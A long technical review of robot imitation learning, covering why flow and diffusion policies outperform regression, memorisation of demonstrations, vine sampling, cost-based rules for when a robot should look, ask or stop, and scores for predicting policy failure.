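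A third test gives the common account a little more support. Pan and colleagues recorded new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise set to zero, so that the same observation always led to the same action. Flow matching still beat regression, by 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 on the original human demonstrations. The gap fell from 20 points to 8, though they call the narrowing slight. Variety in the human demonstrations may therefore explain a fair part of flow matching's advantage on this task, although a trained policy's demonstrations probably differ from a person's in other ways too.

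### Why the second option disappears

Pan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the data are sparse. Suppose one operator passes the box on the left when it is 40.1 centimetres from the arm, and another passes it on the right when it is 40.3 centimetres away. These look like the same scene to a person, but the network receives two different inputs, each with one correct answer. It can fit both without using the noise, by switching sides somewhere between the two distances.

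Real observations have many more dimensions than a single distance. Covering a space of d dimensions with two points along each takes 2^d examples, which is over a million for 20 dimensions. A few hundred demonstrations will rarely include two conflicting actions for nearly identical images.

The kitchen task shows how such a policy can still look versatile. Each of its 566 human demonstrations completes four of seven subtasks, in various orders. Over 1,000 episodes per method, the regression policy completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the flow policy. A regression policy always gives the same output for the same observation, so its variety across episodes must come from small differences in what it observes, not from keeping several options open at any one moment.

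Generative models can represent several modes when training favors it. In Pan and colleagues' toy example with two actions at the same point, the flow model learned both. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a policy by reward instead of imitation, in a simple world with goals placed symmetrically around the agent. The policy's actions consistently had more than one mode at points midway between goals.

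Sparse data may not be the only cause. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, ten separate runs with the T-shaped block produced policies that nearly always chose one direction despite balanced training, and the direction differed between runs. Sparse data alone would more likely produce a policy that pushes clockwise from some starting positions and anticlockwise from others.

The smoothness of the network's function may make a policy lose modes. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth function from noise to action cannot give much probability to many well-separated modes. In the box example, to send negative noise to −1 and positive noise to +1, the policy's output has to jump as the noise crosses zero. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the noise, it needs a band of noise at least 1/L wide to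 get from −0.5 to +0.5, and everything in that band hits the box. About 4% of samples land there with L = 10, and about 20% with L = 2. A policy that always goes right has no such band, so losing a mode can make the robot safer.

Sometimes a policy's designers remove the options. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used imitation method, learns a hidden variable that can encode different ways of doing a task. According to Gao and colleagues, ACT fixes that variable at its average value during evaluation.

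### Two steps and no distribution

If variety doesn't explain why generative policies do better on precise tasks, something else about them must. Pan and colleagues isolated it by building a policy that trains with noise and refines its output repeatedly, as flow matching does, but does not learn a distribution.

The network f takes an observation o and a rough action, and outputs a better action. (It also receives a number saying which step it is on.) For a demonstrated action a and random noise ε, training minimises

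‖f(o, 0) − a‖² + ‖f(o, 0.9a + 0.1ε) − a‖²

The first term is ordinary regression. The second trains the network to recover the demonstrated action from a slightly noisy copy. When the robot runs, the first step produces a guess, and the second step takes 0.9 times that guess as input and refines it. Neither step adds noise, so the same observation always gives the same action.

On Tool-Hang with one of the network designs, regression succeeded 46% of the time, flow matching with nine steps 66%, and the two-step policy 74%. Removing the second step lowered the two-step policy's success rate to 54%, and removing the noise instead lowered it to 33%. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the two-step policy reached 82.2%, about the same as flow matching. But it was unreliable on one task with another network design and camera images, where its best saved version succeeded 90% of the time and its last five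 averaged 4%.

If 70% of operators went right at the box, the first step of a perfectly trained two-step policy outputs the mean, 0.4, which would cause a collision. The second step receives 0.36. A noisy copy of +1 would be near 0.9 and a noisy copy of −1 near −0.9, so 0.36 is far more likely to have come from +1, and the network outputs almost exactly +1. The arm clears the box without the policy representing the left-hand route. If operators split 50/50, the first step outputs 0, which is equally likely to have come from +1 or −1, so the second step also outputs 0 and the arm crashes.

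### Fluent motion in the wrong place

The second step pulls a poor guess towards an action an operator took. Pan and colleagues call this tendency manifold adherence, where the manifold is the set of actions that experts take in similar situations. They argue that it explains the success of generative policies better than variety does.

Regression, flow matching and the two-step policy had similar prediction errors on held-out demonstrations. With one network design, going from one flow step to nine left the error at 0.053 but raised success from 36% to 58%. A robot's small mistakes soon take it to states that no demonstration contains, so the team tested the policies on such states. They added small random changes to expert actions, used the simulator to compute where the arm ended up, and had each policy predict the next action from there.

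To score an action a, they found the most similar training states and collected the expert actions from them as the columns of a matrix A. The score is

min_c ‖a − Ac‖

which is the part of the action that no combination of the neighbouring expert actions can reproduce. Lower is better. Flow matching and the two-step policy scored lower than regression. In a related illustration with the T-shaped block, a flow policy with more steps produced paths that went round the side of the block instead of into it.

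This score measures whether a prediction uses the same kinds of movement as the neighbouring experts, but it can miss a movement of the wrong size or in the opposite direction. Suppose an action is two numbers, a sideways shift and an upward shift, and the neighbouring experts all moved purely sideways, by 1 or 2 units. A prediction of 1.5 units sideways and 0.3 up scores 0.3. A prediction of 1.5 units sideways in the opposite direction scores a perfect 0, because it is a multiple of what the experts did, and so does an action of all zeros.

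A generative policy's wrong action may therefore look fluent. This is an inference from the results, and Pan and colleagues did not test it. If a policy drifts off course but outputs something close to expert motion, an onlooker sees a smooth reach towards the wrong place, without the wobble that might prompt someone to stop the robot. A regression policy's errors may be easier to spot because they look less like an operator's movements.

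The inference probably has limits, because the test used small disturbances rather than camera failures. When Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera for π0.5, a flow-matching policy, its gripper opened and closed erratically.

Why generative policies stay closer to expert motion is unknown. The box calculation above relies on conflicting demonstrations, but Pan and colleagues found the effect in policies that showed no separate modes. A regression network trained on the same expert actions should also learn to stay near them. When Pan and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in a simplified linear model with standard regularisation (a penalty on large weights), it did not appear. Their explanation of why staying closer helps, that precise tasks tolerate errors in some directions much better than in others, is also a conjecture.

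### A cup, a cat and a dog

A more radical explanation is that a diffusion policy memorizes the demonstrations and replays one. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that the policy in effect finds the training image most like the current one and outputs the action sequence recorded with it. They point out that such policies typically have over 100 million parameters but only 50 to 200 training demonstrations, and that engineers keep training them well after the usual signs of overfitting appear.

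They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in 30 evenly spaced positions. Each position had one demonstration, so the data contained no competing ways to grasp the same cup. They then compared the robot's motions in new situations with the recorded ones, using the similarity score

S = 1 − d(r, 1) ÷ d(1, 2)

Here d(r, 1) is the average distance between the robot's motion and the closest recorded motion, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that recording and the second closest. If the first distance is 1 millimetre and the second is 50 millimetres, the score is 0.98. A motion halfway between the two recordings would score 0.5.

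When the cup stood between training positions, the policy's motion closely matched one of the four nearest recordings. A policy that had learned how the reach generally depends on the cup's position should have blended the neighbouring motions. The tested policy also kept to recorded motions when the team slid the cup out of the scene camera's view, changed the shadows or added a hammer and a roll of tape.

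In one test, the team replaced the scene camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog, and the policy still output something very close to a recorded cup grasp. Across the unfamiliar images, it mostly fell back on one or two of its 30 recorded motions, much as the VLAs tended to do one particular kitchen task when given an empty instruction. A high score doesn't show whether the motion was the right one. The policy retrieved the correct recording in five of seven altered conditions.

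This is a bad result for a robot that has lost its view, because the nearest stored motion is always available and always looks competent. But the test was easier than it sounds, because the cup stayed in a training position and the policy had its wrist camera as well as the cat image.

He and colleagues also built an explicit lookup table. A small network turns the images and gripper position into a short code, and the robot replays the recorded motion with the nearest code. The table matched the diffusion policy on the 30 training positions, and each lookup took about 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy. Unlike the diffusion policy, the table also gives a similarity score for the nearest match, so it can trigger a fallback when the score is too low. The cutoff is a matter of judgement. With images alone as input, a strict cutoff rejected all seven altered conditions,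 and a looser one rejected two.

The lookup explanation fits this experiment well, but the experiment covers only one easy grasping task with few demonstrations. In slides for a later version of the work, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) report similar replay in simulated tasks. Simple lookup seems not to be enough for precise tasks. Pan and colleagues tried a policy that blends the actions of the five most similar recorded states, and it succeeded on Tool-Hang at most 12% of the time. This doesn't rule out replay, because blending five recordings differs from copying one, but a trained policy on that task probably does more than retrieve recorded actions.

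### Recording several actions at one moment

If policies lose their options because each image comes with one action, recording more actions per image should restore those options. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (November 2026). Their method, vine sampling, queries the demonstrator k times from exactly the same state at some moments during a demonstration and records all k actions. The demonstration then continues along one path, with the alternatives branching off it.

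The first experiment used an artificial task in which every observation has four separate, equally likely ranges of correct action. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 observation-action pairs. One had 1,000 observations with one action each, another had 100 observations with ten actions each, and the third had ten observations with 100 actions each.

All three policies largely reproduced their training actions, so the options they could produce depended on the training data. When trained on one action per observation, the policy produced valid actions in a single range, and drawing 100 samples instead of ten revealed almost no others. When trained on 100 actions per observation, it spread its valid actions evenly over all four ranges. Ten samples are usually enough to show such a spread, since ten random actions include all four ranges about 78% of the time.

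The team next tested a simulated robot with a suction gripper, which unloaded four boxes from a truck in two dimensions. The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program that goes through the possible grasps in random order, so it often produces different plans from the same state. The team trained one policy on ordinary recordings and another on vine samples with ten actions per chosen state. Each dataset had 370,000 training samples. In one scene with four possible grasps, ten samples from the vine policy reached three of them, while all ten from the ordinary policy approached the same one.

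The missing options also mattered when a separate program simulated several candidate actions and chose the best. This search worked far better with ten candidates from the vine policy than with 100 from the ordinary one.

Making the samples more random was a poor substitute. The team added noise to the ordinary policy's representation of the image until its actions varied as much overall as the demonstrator's. Without a search to filter out bad actions, this policy failed more often than it had before the noise was added, probably because its motions became less precise. The spread of a policy's actions does not reliably show how many good actions exist or how many the policy has found.

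Collecting the truck data with vine sampling took about 30 times as much computing as ordinary recording. The method also needs a demonstrator that can demonstrate repeatedly from the same state. A planning program can do that easily, but a person steering a real arm would have to put everything back after each attempt.

Collecting several answers from each state might, however, help with the pane of glass that the camera cannot see. If both sides of the box are open, ten answers from one state should include both left and right. If glass blocks one side and the operator can see it, all ten should go the other way, even if the answers from another scene with an identical image differ. Someone inspecting the grouped data could then tell a free choice from a hidden danger. Ordinary training would still mix the groups, so the policy would not learn the difference. Chew Chia and colleagues did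 not test this, and deliberately chose a side view of the truck that hides nothing important.

### Would larger datasets bring the options back?

In simple settings, trained diffusion policies do keep several options open. When Chew Chia et al. increased the artificial dataset from 1,000 pairs to 100,000, the policy with one action per observation caught up with the others. It had stopped copying individual examples and started to combine information from neighbouring ones. He et al. saw a similar change when they trained a diffusion model on points from the outline of a star. A large network reproduced the training points when there were few of them and drew the whole star when there were many.

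The number of training samples can be misleading, however. The ordinary truck policy had 370,000 samples and still favoured one grasp, because they came from only 2,000 episodes and neighbouring moments in an episode are nearly identical. The important quantity is how often different episodes reach nearly the same state and then diverge. A robot company could add thousands of hours of data from new kitchens without recording many pairs of episodes like this.

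Pretraining on other data seems to change how a policy handles unfamiliar scenes. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the later version of the cup study, trained three kinds of policy on the same demonstrations. The diffusion policy replayed recorded motions. ACT blended them but handled unfamiliar images poorly. GR00T, which was pretrained on a lot of robot data, blended motions and handled unfamiliar images well, although the slides describe its behaviour on those images as a mixture of blending and replay.

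Blending is evidence that a policy is more than a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the policy keeps two routes open. A blend of two reaches works when the cup is halfway between two training positions, but it causes a collision when a box is in the way. Pan and colleagues' results for π0 don't settle the question either, because the study compared success rates on LIBERO and left the question of several modes in multi-task training to future research. Chew Chia and colleagues also leave open whether large robot models still have too little data for their size.

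Larger datasets will probably restore some harmless variety, such as a second way round the box or another box to unload first. They would help less when a robot is shown a picture of a cat instead of its camera view. A policy with a thousand recorded motions to draw on has more ways to respond to the cat, but stopping won't be one of them unless the recordings include an example of holding still for a meaningless image.

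## When is pausing or asking better than moving, and why does imitation not learn it?

A robot should pause or ask when the expected harm from a wrong motion outweighs the disruption of interrupting the task. Behaviour cloning doesn't teach this because its loss includes neither the harm nor the disruption, and because demonstrators can usually see well enough not to need help.

### When to ask

Suppose the kitchen robot will break the half-hidden mug if it reaches for the wrong side. Breaking the mug costs the owner C = 50 minutes of sweeping and shopping, and answering a question costs c = 2 minutes. If p is the probability that the motion is wrong, acting costs pC on average and asking costs c. The robot should therefore ask when

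p > c ÷ C

For this mug the threshold is 2 ÷ 50, so the robot should act only if the probability of error is below 4%. If the mug is plastic and a mistake takes only 4 minutes to mop up, the threshold rises to 50%. The robot's best choice can therefore differ between the two mugs even if they look equally hard to grasp.

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a system may decline to classify an input. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived both the best rule for declining and the relation between errors and refusals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based version of the rule to the same paper.

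The calculation assumes that the person always answers correctly. If 2% of answers are wrong and each wrong answer breaks the mug, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.02 × 50 = 3 minutes, and the threshold rises to 6%. The loss from stopping also depends on what the robot is doing at the time. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) took policies that were supposed to refuse a prohibited task and gave them control partway through it. Several completed the task, and some of the other responses were unsafe, such as dropping a bottle.

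The robot also needs a good estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If the robot estimates a 2% chance of error and the true figure is 10%, it reaches for the mug and loses an average of 5 minutes, when a question would have taken 2.

### The value of a second look

Suppose the robot can turn its wrist camera to the bright side, which takes half a minute and reveals the handle 80% of the time. At even odds, acting at once loses 25 minutes on average, and asking takes 2. Looking first, and asking only if the handle is still hidden, takes an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 minutes.

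The table gives the expected loss in minutes for other probabilities, assuming that a failed look leaves the probability unchanged. After a failed look, the robot either acts or asks, whichever has the lower expected loss.

| Probability of error | Act at once | Ask at once | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 2 | 0.9 |

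If the robot can take a second look, it should act at once only when the probability of error is below 1.25%, rather than 4%. Even with the plastic mug, looking first is best when that probability is above about 16%. A second look is less disruptive than interrupting someone, so it is worthwhile in many cases where interrupting is not.

However, looking helps only if it gives the robot new information. If the wrist camera is dazzled too, looking and then asking takes 2.5 minutes, which is worse than asking straight away. Likewise, waiting half a minute makes sense if a cloud is about to cover the sun, but if the camera has failed, waiting only delays the question.

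### Why the loss ignores these costs

As Gao and colleagues explain, behaviour cloning trains a probabilistic policy to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

−Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

The sum contains observations and actions, but not C or c. If the owner replaces the plastic mug with a china one of the same shape and colour, C rises from 4 to 50 and the threshold for asking falls from 50% to 4%. The recordings don't change, so the loss and the policy that minimises it stay the same.

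Regression has the same problem. A one-centimetre error adds the same amount to the loss whether it sends the gripper into empty air or into a wine glass.

If the demonstrators grasped the mug on the right in half of the matching images and at the back in the other half, a perfect imitator is wrong half the time and loses an average of 25 minutes. It never asks, because the demonstrators never ask in the data.

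The consequences of mistakes can still affect the recordings indirectly. An operator who knows that glass is expensive may slow down near it, and the policy can learn to do the same when it sees glass. That would be useful, but the policy would be responding to a visible hazard. To apply the rule for asking, it would have to respond to its own chance of being wrong, which the operator's behaviour rarely reflects.

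### Teachers who never need to ask

Weihs and colleagues define the imitation gap as the difference between a teacher's behaviour and the best imitation of it. One example is the imitator that wandered their corridor at random. In another, Poisoned Doors, a safe option is available but the teacher never uses it.

In a version with four doors, one door opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. Each time, one of these three, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. An imitator without this knowledge picks one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.67. It would get 1 from the coded door, but it has no examples of opening that door because the teacher never does.

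In experiments on this task, imitation scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a reward, scored 0, probably because it learned to avoid the risky doors but never found the code. The team's method, which scored 1, trains a second imitator to measure how well the student's observations predict the teacher's action. The student mostly copies the teacher where the observations predict the action well, and mostly learns from reward elsewhere.

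Like the teacher, an operator who can see the mug's handle has no reason to turn the wrist camera or ask. *Vision in Action* calls this mismatch between what the operator sees and the robot's training data a critical gap. Its remedy is to show the operator a view built from the robot's own camera, so she has to look around as the robot would.

This could add second looks to the data, but probably not questions. An operator who can't find the handle will keep looking until she finds it, unless the recording procedure gives her someone to ask.

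### Does a penalty for failure teach caution?

Reinforcement learning can take costs into account because designers can put them in the reward. The best evidence that this works on real robots is about looking. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained arms to search for objects by maximising

E[exp(A ÷ β) log π(a | z)]

Here z is what the robot has observed so far. A, the advantage, is an estimate of how much better the action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation, and the constant β controls how much A matters. If A is always zero, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −1 counts 0.37 times as much.

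During training, the network that estimates A also receives information the policy lacks, such as the object's true position. Its estimate can therefore reflect that turning towards a shelf was useful even before the toy comes into view.

In one simulated task, the arm had only a wrist camera and had to find an object before picking it up. A policy trained with this method learned to scan the workspace and succeeded every time. A policy that copied an expert that knew the object's position levelled off at 80% success. The expert always went straight to the object, so the policy copying it learned to approach the middle of the workspace and failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view.

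The team also tested a real Franka arm that searched shelves and cabinets for a toy, then used π0 to grasp it. Across four versions of the task, the new method succeeded in 40% to 50% of attempts, compared with 15% to 20% for behaviour cloning. The reward alone doesn't explain this, because success ranged from zero to 40% when the network estimating A had no extra information. The real arm's search policies trained only on recorded data, so the recordings had to include some useful searching.

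These robots learned to look, but they could not ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that runs alongside a four-legged Spot robot's navigation software and chooses between carrying on and alerting a human supervisor.

The reward in training depends on how much new ground the robot explores. The robot earns between 6 and 11 points for an alert if the supervisor helps and it then makes progress. It loses a point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody helps and it gets going by itself. Like c, this last penalty discourages unnecessary interruptions.

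The policy trained on simulated data, and 20 people then supervised the real robot while also checking objects it had detected. Each person did a ten-minute session with the learned alerts, one with rule-based alerts and one with none. The rules triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for ten. These are the averages per session:

| Measure | No alerts | Rule-based alerts | Learned alerts |
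|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

A robot can therefore learn when to ask if its reward accounts for the value of people's time. But the robot in this experiment asked about getting stuck, which it can usually recover from, while the kitchen robot has to ask before it breaks anything. The experiment's alert policy was also separate from the software that moved the robot, so the result doesn't show that a visuomotor policy would learn to ask by itself.

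Penalties for accidents can also make robots more careful, but they are hard to set. *The One RING* (2024) added a penalty of 0.1 per collision when training a navigation policy. The collision rate fell from 7.77% to 4.03%, and the robot took more conservative routes. In simulated crowds, *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found that agents navigated best with a penalty of about 0.05 and worse when it was much higher or lower. When *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty for a robot that had to press a button, policies trained with an existing method stopped touching the button.

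A high penalty for failure can make a robot useless if it has no easy way to resolve its uncertainty. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 20, and the robot fails 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points on average, so a robot that can only act or do nothing should do nothing, which scores 0. If it can also ask a question, which loses 0.2 points but lets it succeed, asking is worth 0.8.

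Another approach is to limit total harm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which trains a policy to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping expected safety costs within a fixed budget. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that current methods enforce such budgets through soft penalties, which often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It instead estimates which states the robot can safely operate in. The policy learns to do the task inside that region and to get back to safety when the robot nears the edge. Compared with SafeVLA, this reduced safety costs by an average of 57% and raised the success rate by 0.13.

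Even a well-chosen penalty can only teach a robot about dangers that come up in training. If the robot never hits anything there because its camera image is black, nothing teaches it that black images are dangerous. It may learn to keep its distance from glasses it can see and still reach confidently when the image is black.

### Could unfamiliar images trigger caution automatically?

Networks may have a default output for unfamiliar input, which designers could try to make safe. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant close to the best answer it could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a network trained on squared error, it is the average training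 answer.

The pattern appeared in eight datasets of images and text, with three kinds of loss. This seems to happen because a trained network's weights respond strongly to features like those in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches those features less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constants, which training has set close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

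Kang and colleagues used this to make an image classifier abstain. The classifier received 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it to predict the score of each option and had it choose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, guessing without looking at the image scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. As they added noise to the images, the predicted score for each class moved towards −3.5 and the classifier abstained more often.

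An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, even when it had the option. No training image had "abstain" as its correct answer, so the best blind guess was one of the ten classes. On familiar images, the two networks scored about equally well.

A cloned policy resembles the ordinary classifier. If a regression policy drifted completely to its constant output, it would produce the average demonstrated action. That might be a small movement if actions are shifts in position, but if they are target positions, the arm would move to an average pose even if something was in the way. A generative policy that ignored its images would sample from all the motions in its training data.

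The robot evidence fits this only loosely. A partial drift towards the average would explain why commands shrank under blackout, but not why the gripper became erratic. The cup-grasping policy's response to the cat picture was nearly constant but not close to an average. In both experiments, the policy still had another working camera. Kang and colleagues did not test imitation learning, which they suggest for future research.

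They also found exceptions. Images that an attacker had altered to fool the network moved its outputs away from the constant. Speckled noise did the same to a network that estimated people's ages from photographs: its age estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because the speckles looked like wrinkles. A smudged lens could similarly produce a strong, wrong signal instead of a weak one.

To use the same method, a robot would need to predict how much time it would lose by making each possible motion and by asking. Suppose the training data include failures, and a particular reach is right in only one scene out of ten. That reach loses an average of 0.9 × 50 = 45 minutes, while asking loses 2, so a network whose predictions drifted towards the averages would choose to ask. But if the data contain only successful demonstrations, every recorded motion loses an average of zero minutes,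 and the same drift would make the robot act.

### When caution does harm

Too much caution can leave a robot unable to act. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. When a crowd becomes complex enough, a robot's planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Uncertainty about where people will be grows the further ahead the software predicts, but it can't be the only cause of freezing. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that the robot can freeze even with a perfect prediction of each person's path. If people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. In reality they would move apart to let it through, but the software doesn't account for this because it predicts each person separately.

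The detours can be dangerous too. In one run in a university dining hall, the robot hit a wall while trying to make room for people. Over 488 runs, the best planner that accounted for cooperation did about as well as a person steering the robot in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. It overestimated the danger of going forward, so a rule that compares p with c ÷ C would have made it stop too often.

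Asking for help can also fail when many robots need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

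Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars stopping where they were or pulling over with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

The rule for asking treats c as fixed, but c rises when requests have to queue. Suppose cars send a support team twelve requests a minute and the team can answer only ten. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 12 minutes. If each minute of waiting counts as much as a minute of the owner's time did in the kitchen example, c rises from 2 to 14, and with C = 50 the threshold for asking rises from 4% to 28%. A car that still asked at 4% would ask too often and make the queue longer for everyone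 else.

Waymo wrote that it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road. Its update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Information that the whole district has lost power makes a dark traffic light much less ambiguous, so the car has less need to request confirmation.

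## Can a policy's own signals show that it is about to fail?

A policy's own signals can reveal many failures, but often only after the robot has dropped or missed something. Some wrong motions produce no warning, and there is little evidence on how the signals behave when the camera image is bad.

The rule for asking requires an estimate of the probability of error, p, which a visuomotor policy doesn't normally output. Researchers instead calculate scores from what the policy already produces, such as its action-token probabilities, the differences between its sampled motions, or its network's internal activations.

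### Two ways to judge a score

Suppose a robot attempts ten tasks. In five of them its confidence is 0.9, and it succeeds four times. In the other five its confidence is 0.5, and it succeeds twice.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups episodes with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ N) × |success rateₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of episodes in group m and N is the total. Both gaps are 0.1 (0.9 against 80%, and 0.5 against 40%), so the calibration error is 0.1.

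AUROC instead measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen failure had lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. The robot's four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. The failure has lower confidence in 12 pairs, and the two confidences are equal in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A robot that succeeds six times in ten and always reports a confidence of 0.6 would have a calibration error of zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would be useless for deciding when to stop. A robot that reported 0.99 before every success and 0.98 before every failure would have an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects both calibration and the ability to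 separate successes from failures. Lower scores are better, and the original robot scores 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the one that always reports 0.6.

### Probabilities of action tokens

For policies that output actions as tokens, such as OpenVLA, the simplest score averages the probabilities of the chosen bins over the D numbers in the action:

c = (1 ÷ D) Σ_d max_k p_{d,k}

Checking a policy's action probabilities for signs of failure takes almost no extra computation, because the policy has already computed them. But they describe the next small movement, which can be highly probable even while the arm is heading for the wrong mug.

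*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested the score on three versions of OpenVLA and three sets of LIBERO tasks, with 500 episodes for each combination. Zollo and Zemel measured confidence before the robot's first movement. For the full-size model, the calibration error ranged from 0.060 to 0.151 and tended to be lower where the robot succeeded more often.

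They then had a language model rewrite each instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and averaged the confidence across the versions. Averaging cancels out some of the variation caused by word choice. It cut calibration error by more than 20% on average, and from 0.088 to 0.052 on the tasks about spatial relations.

The Brier score on those tasks improved only from 0.150 to 0.145. The robot succeeded in 82.8% of the episodes, so reporting 0.828 every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142. Better calibration therefore did little to identify which episodes would fail. When the task is familiar, the first image may contain too little information to predict failure.

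The calibration of the policy's confidence improved until about halfway through an episode, then levelled off or got worse. In one episode, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence fell sharply after 40% of the episode, and it knocked the bottle over. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting a robot make the safe part of its approach before it decides whether to continue.

However, a robot in operation can't identify the halfway point of an episode, because the episode's length isn't known until it ends. Failed episodes also usually run until the time limit, so their halfway point comes later than that of a quick success.

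### Why averaging over an episode hides the failure

Entropy uses the probabilities of all the bins instead of only the chosen one:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy is 0 if one bin has all the probability, 0.69 if the left and right detours round the box have half each, and 5.55 if 256 bins share the probability equally.

A common way to score an episode is to average the entropy over every time step. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenVLA on LIBERO. The average had an AUROC of 0.845 on the spatial tasks but only 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, on the longest tasks.

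Suppose a failed episode lasts 500 steps and has an entropy of 1, except for 50 steps during a bad grasp, when it is 3. The average over the episode is 1.2, so a successful episode with an entropy of 1.3 throughout would look riskier. Taking the highest average over any 50 consecutive steps instead gives 3 for the failure and 1.3 for the success.

Tang and colleagues used a sliding window of this kind, which raised the AUROC on the longest tasks to 0.699. The single highest step did worse than the plain average because successful episodes also have short, harmless spikes. Windows of about 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best.

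Two more changes raised the AUROC to 0.838. One gave more weight to moments when the commands switched direction, and the other learned which parts of the action mattered most. The gripper received the highest weight on every task set. With these settings tuned only on the spatial tasks, the AUROC on the longest tasks was 0.715, so a good part of the final figure depends on having labelled outcomes from similar tasks.

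Episode length may also explain some of the improvement. A failed episode that runs until the time limit contains more windows than a quick success, so it has more chances to produce a high maximum.

### Learning when to ask from token scores

Tang and colleagues designed their formula largely by hand. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) instead trained a small network to recognise patterns in the scores. They used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, to control a real arm in a toy kitchen.

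For each token, the network received the entropy and the chosen token's negative log-probability, −log p, which is large when the choice was improbable. It also received two scores calculated from the raw outputs that the policy converts into probabilities.

The conversion to probabilities discards the overall size of the raw outputs. Two options with outputs of 10 and 10 get 50% each, and so do two options with outputs of 1 and 1. Karli and colleagues treat the outputs as amounts of evidence, α_k, and estimate epistemic uncertainty as

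K ÷ Σ_k (α_k + 1)

where K is the number of top options. This gives 2 ÷ 22 = 0.09 in the first case and 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 in the second. (A related formula uses the same evidence to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.) The interpretation is debatable, because adding the same amount to every raw output leaves the probabilities and the usual training loss unchanged. Nothing in that loss forces the overall size to reflect how much evidence the policy has.

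An expert marked each step where the proposed motion would not advance the task. In familiar set-ups, the trained network identified 78% of these steps, and 80% of its requests for help were justified. A fixed entropy threshold identified 82%, but only 32% of its requests were justified, so the pattern of scores was much more informative than a single cutoff.

The network did much worse when objects were new or in new places, which is when a robot is likely to need help most often. It identified only 43% of the marked steps in these conditions, although 73% of its requests were still justified.

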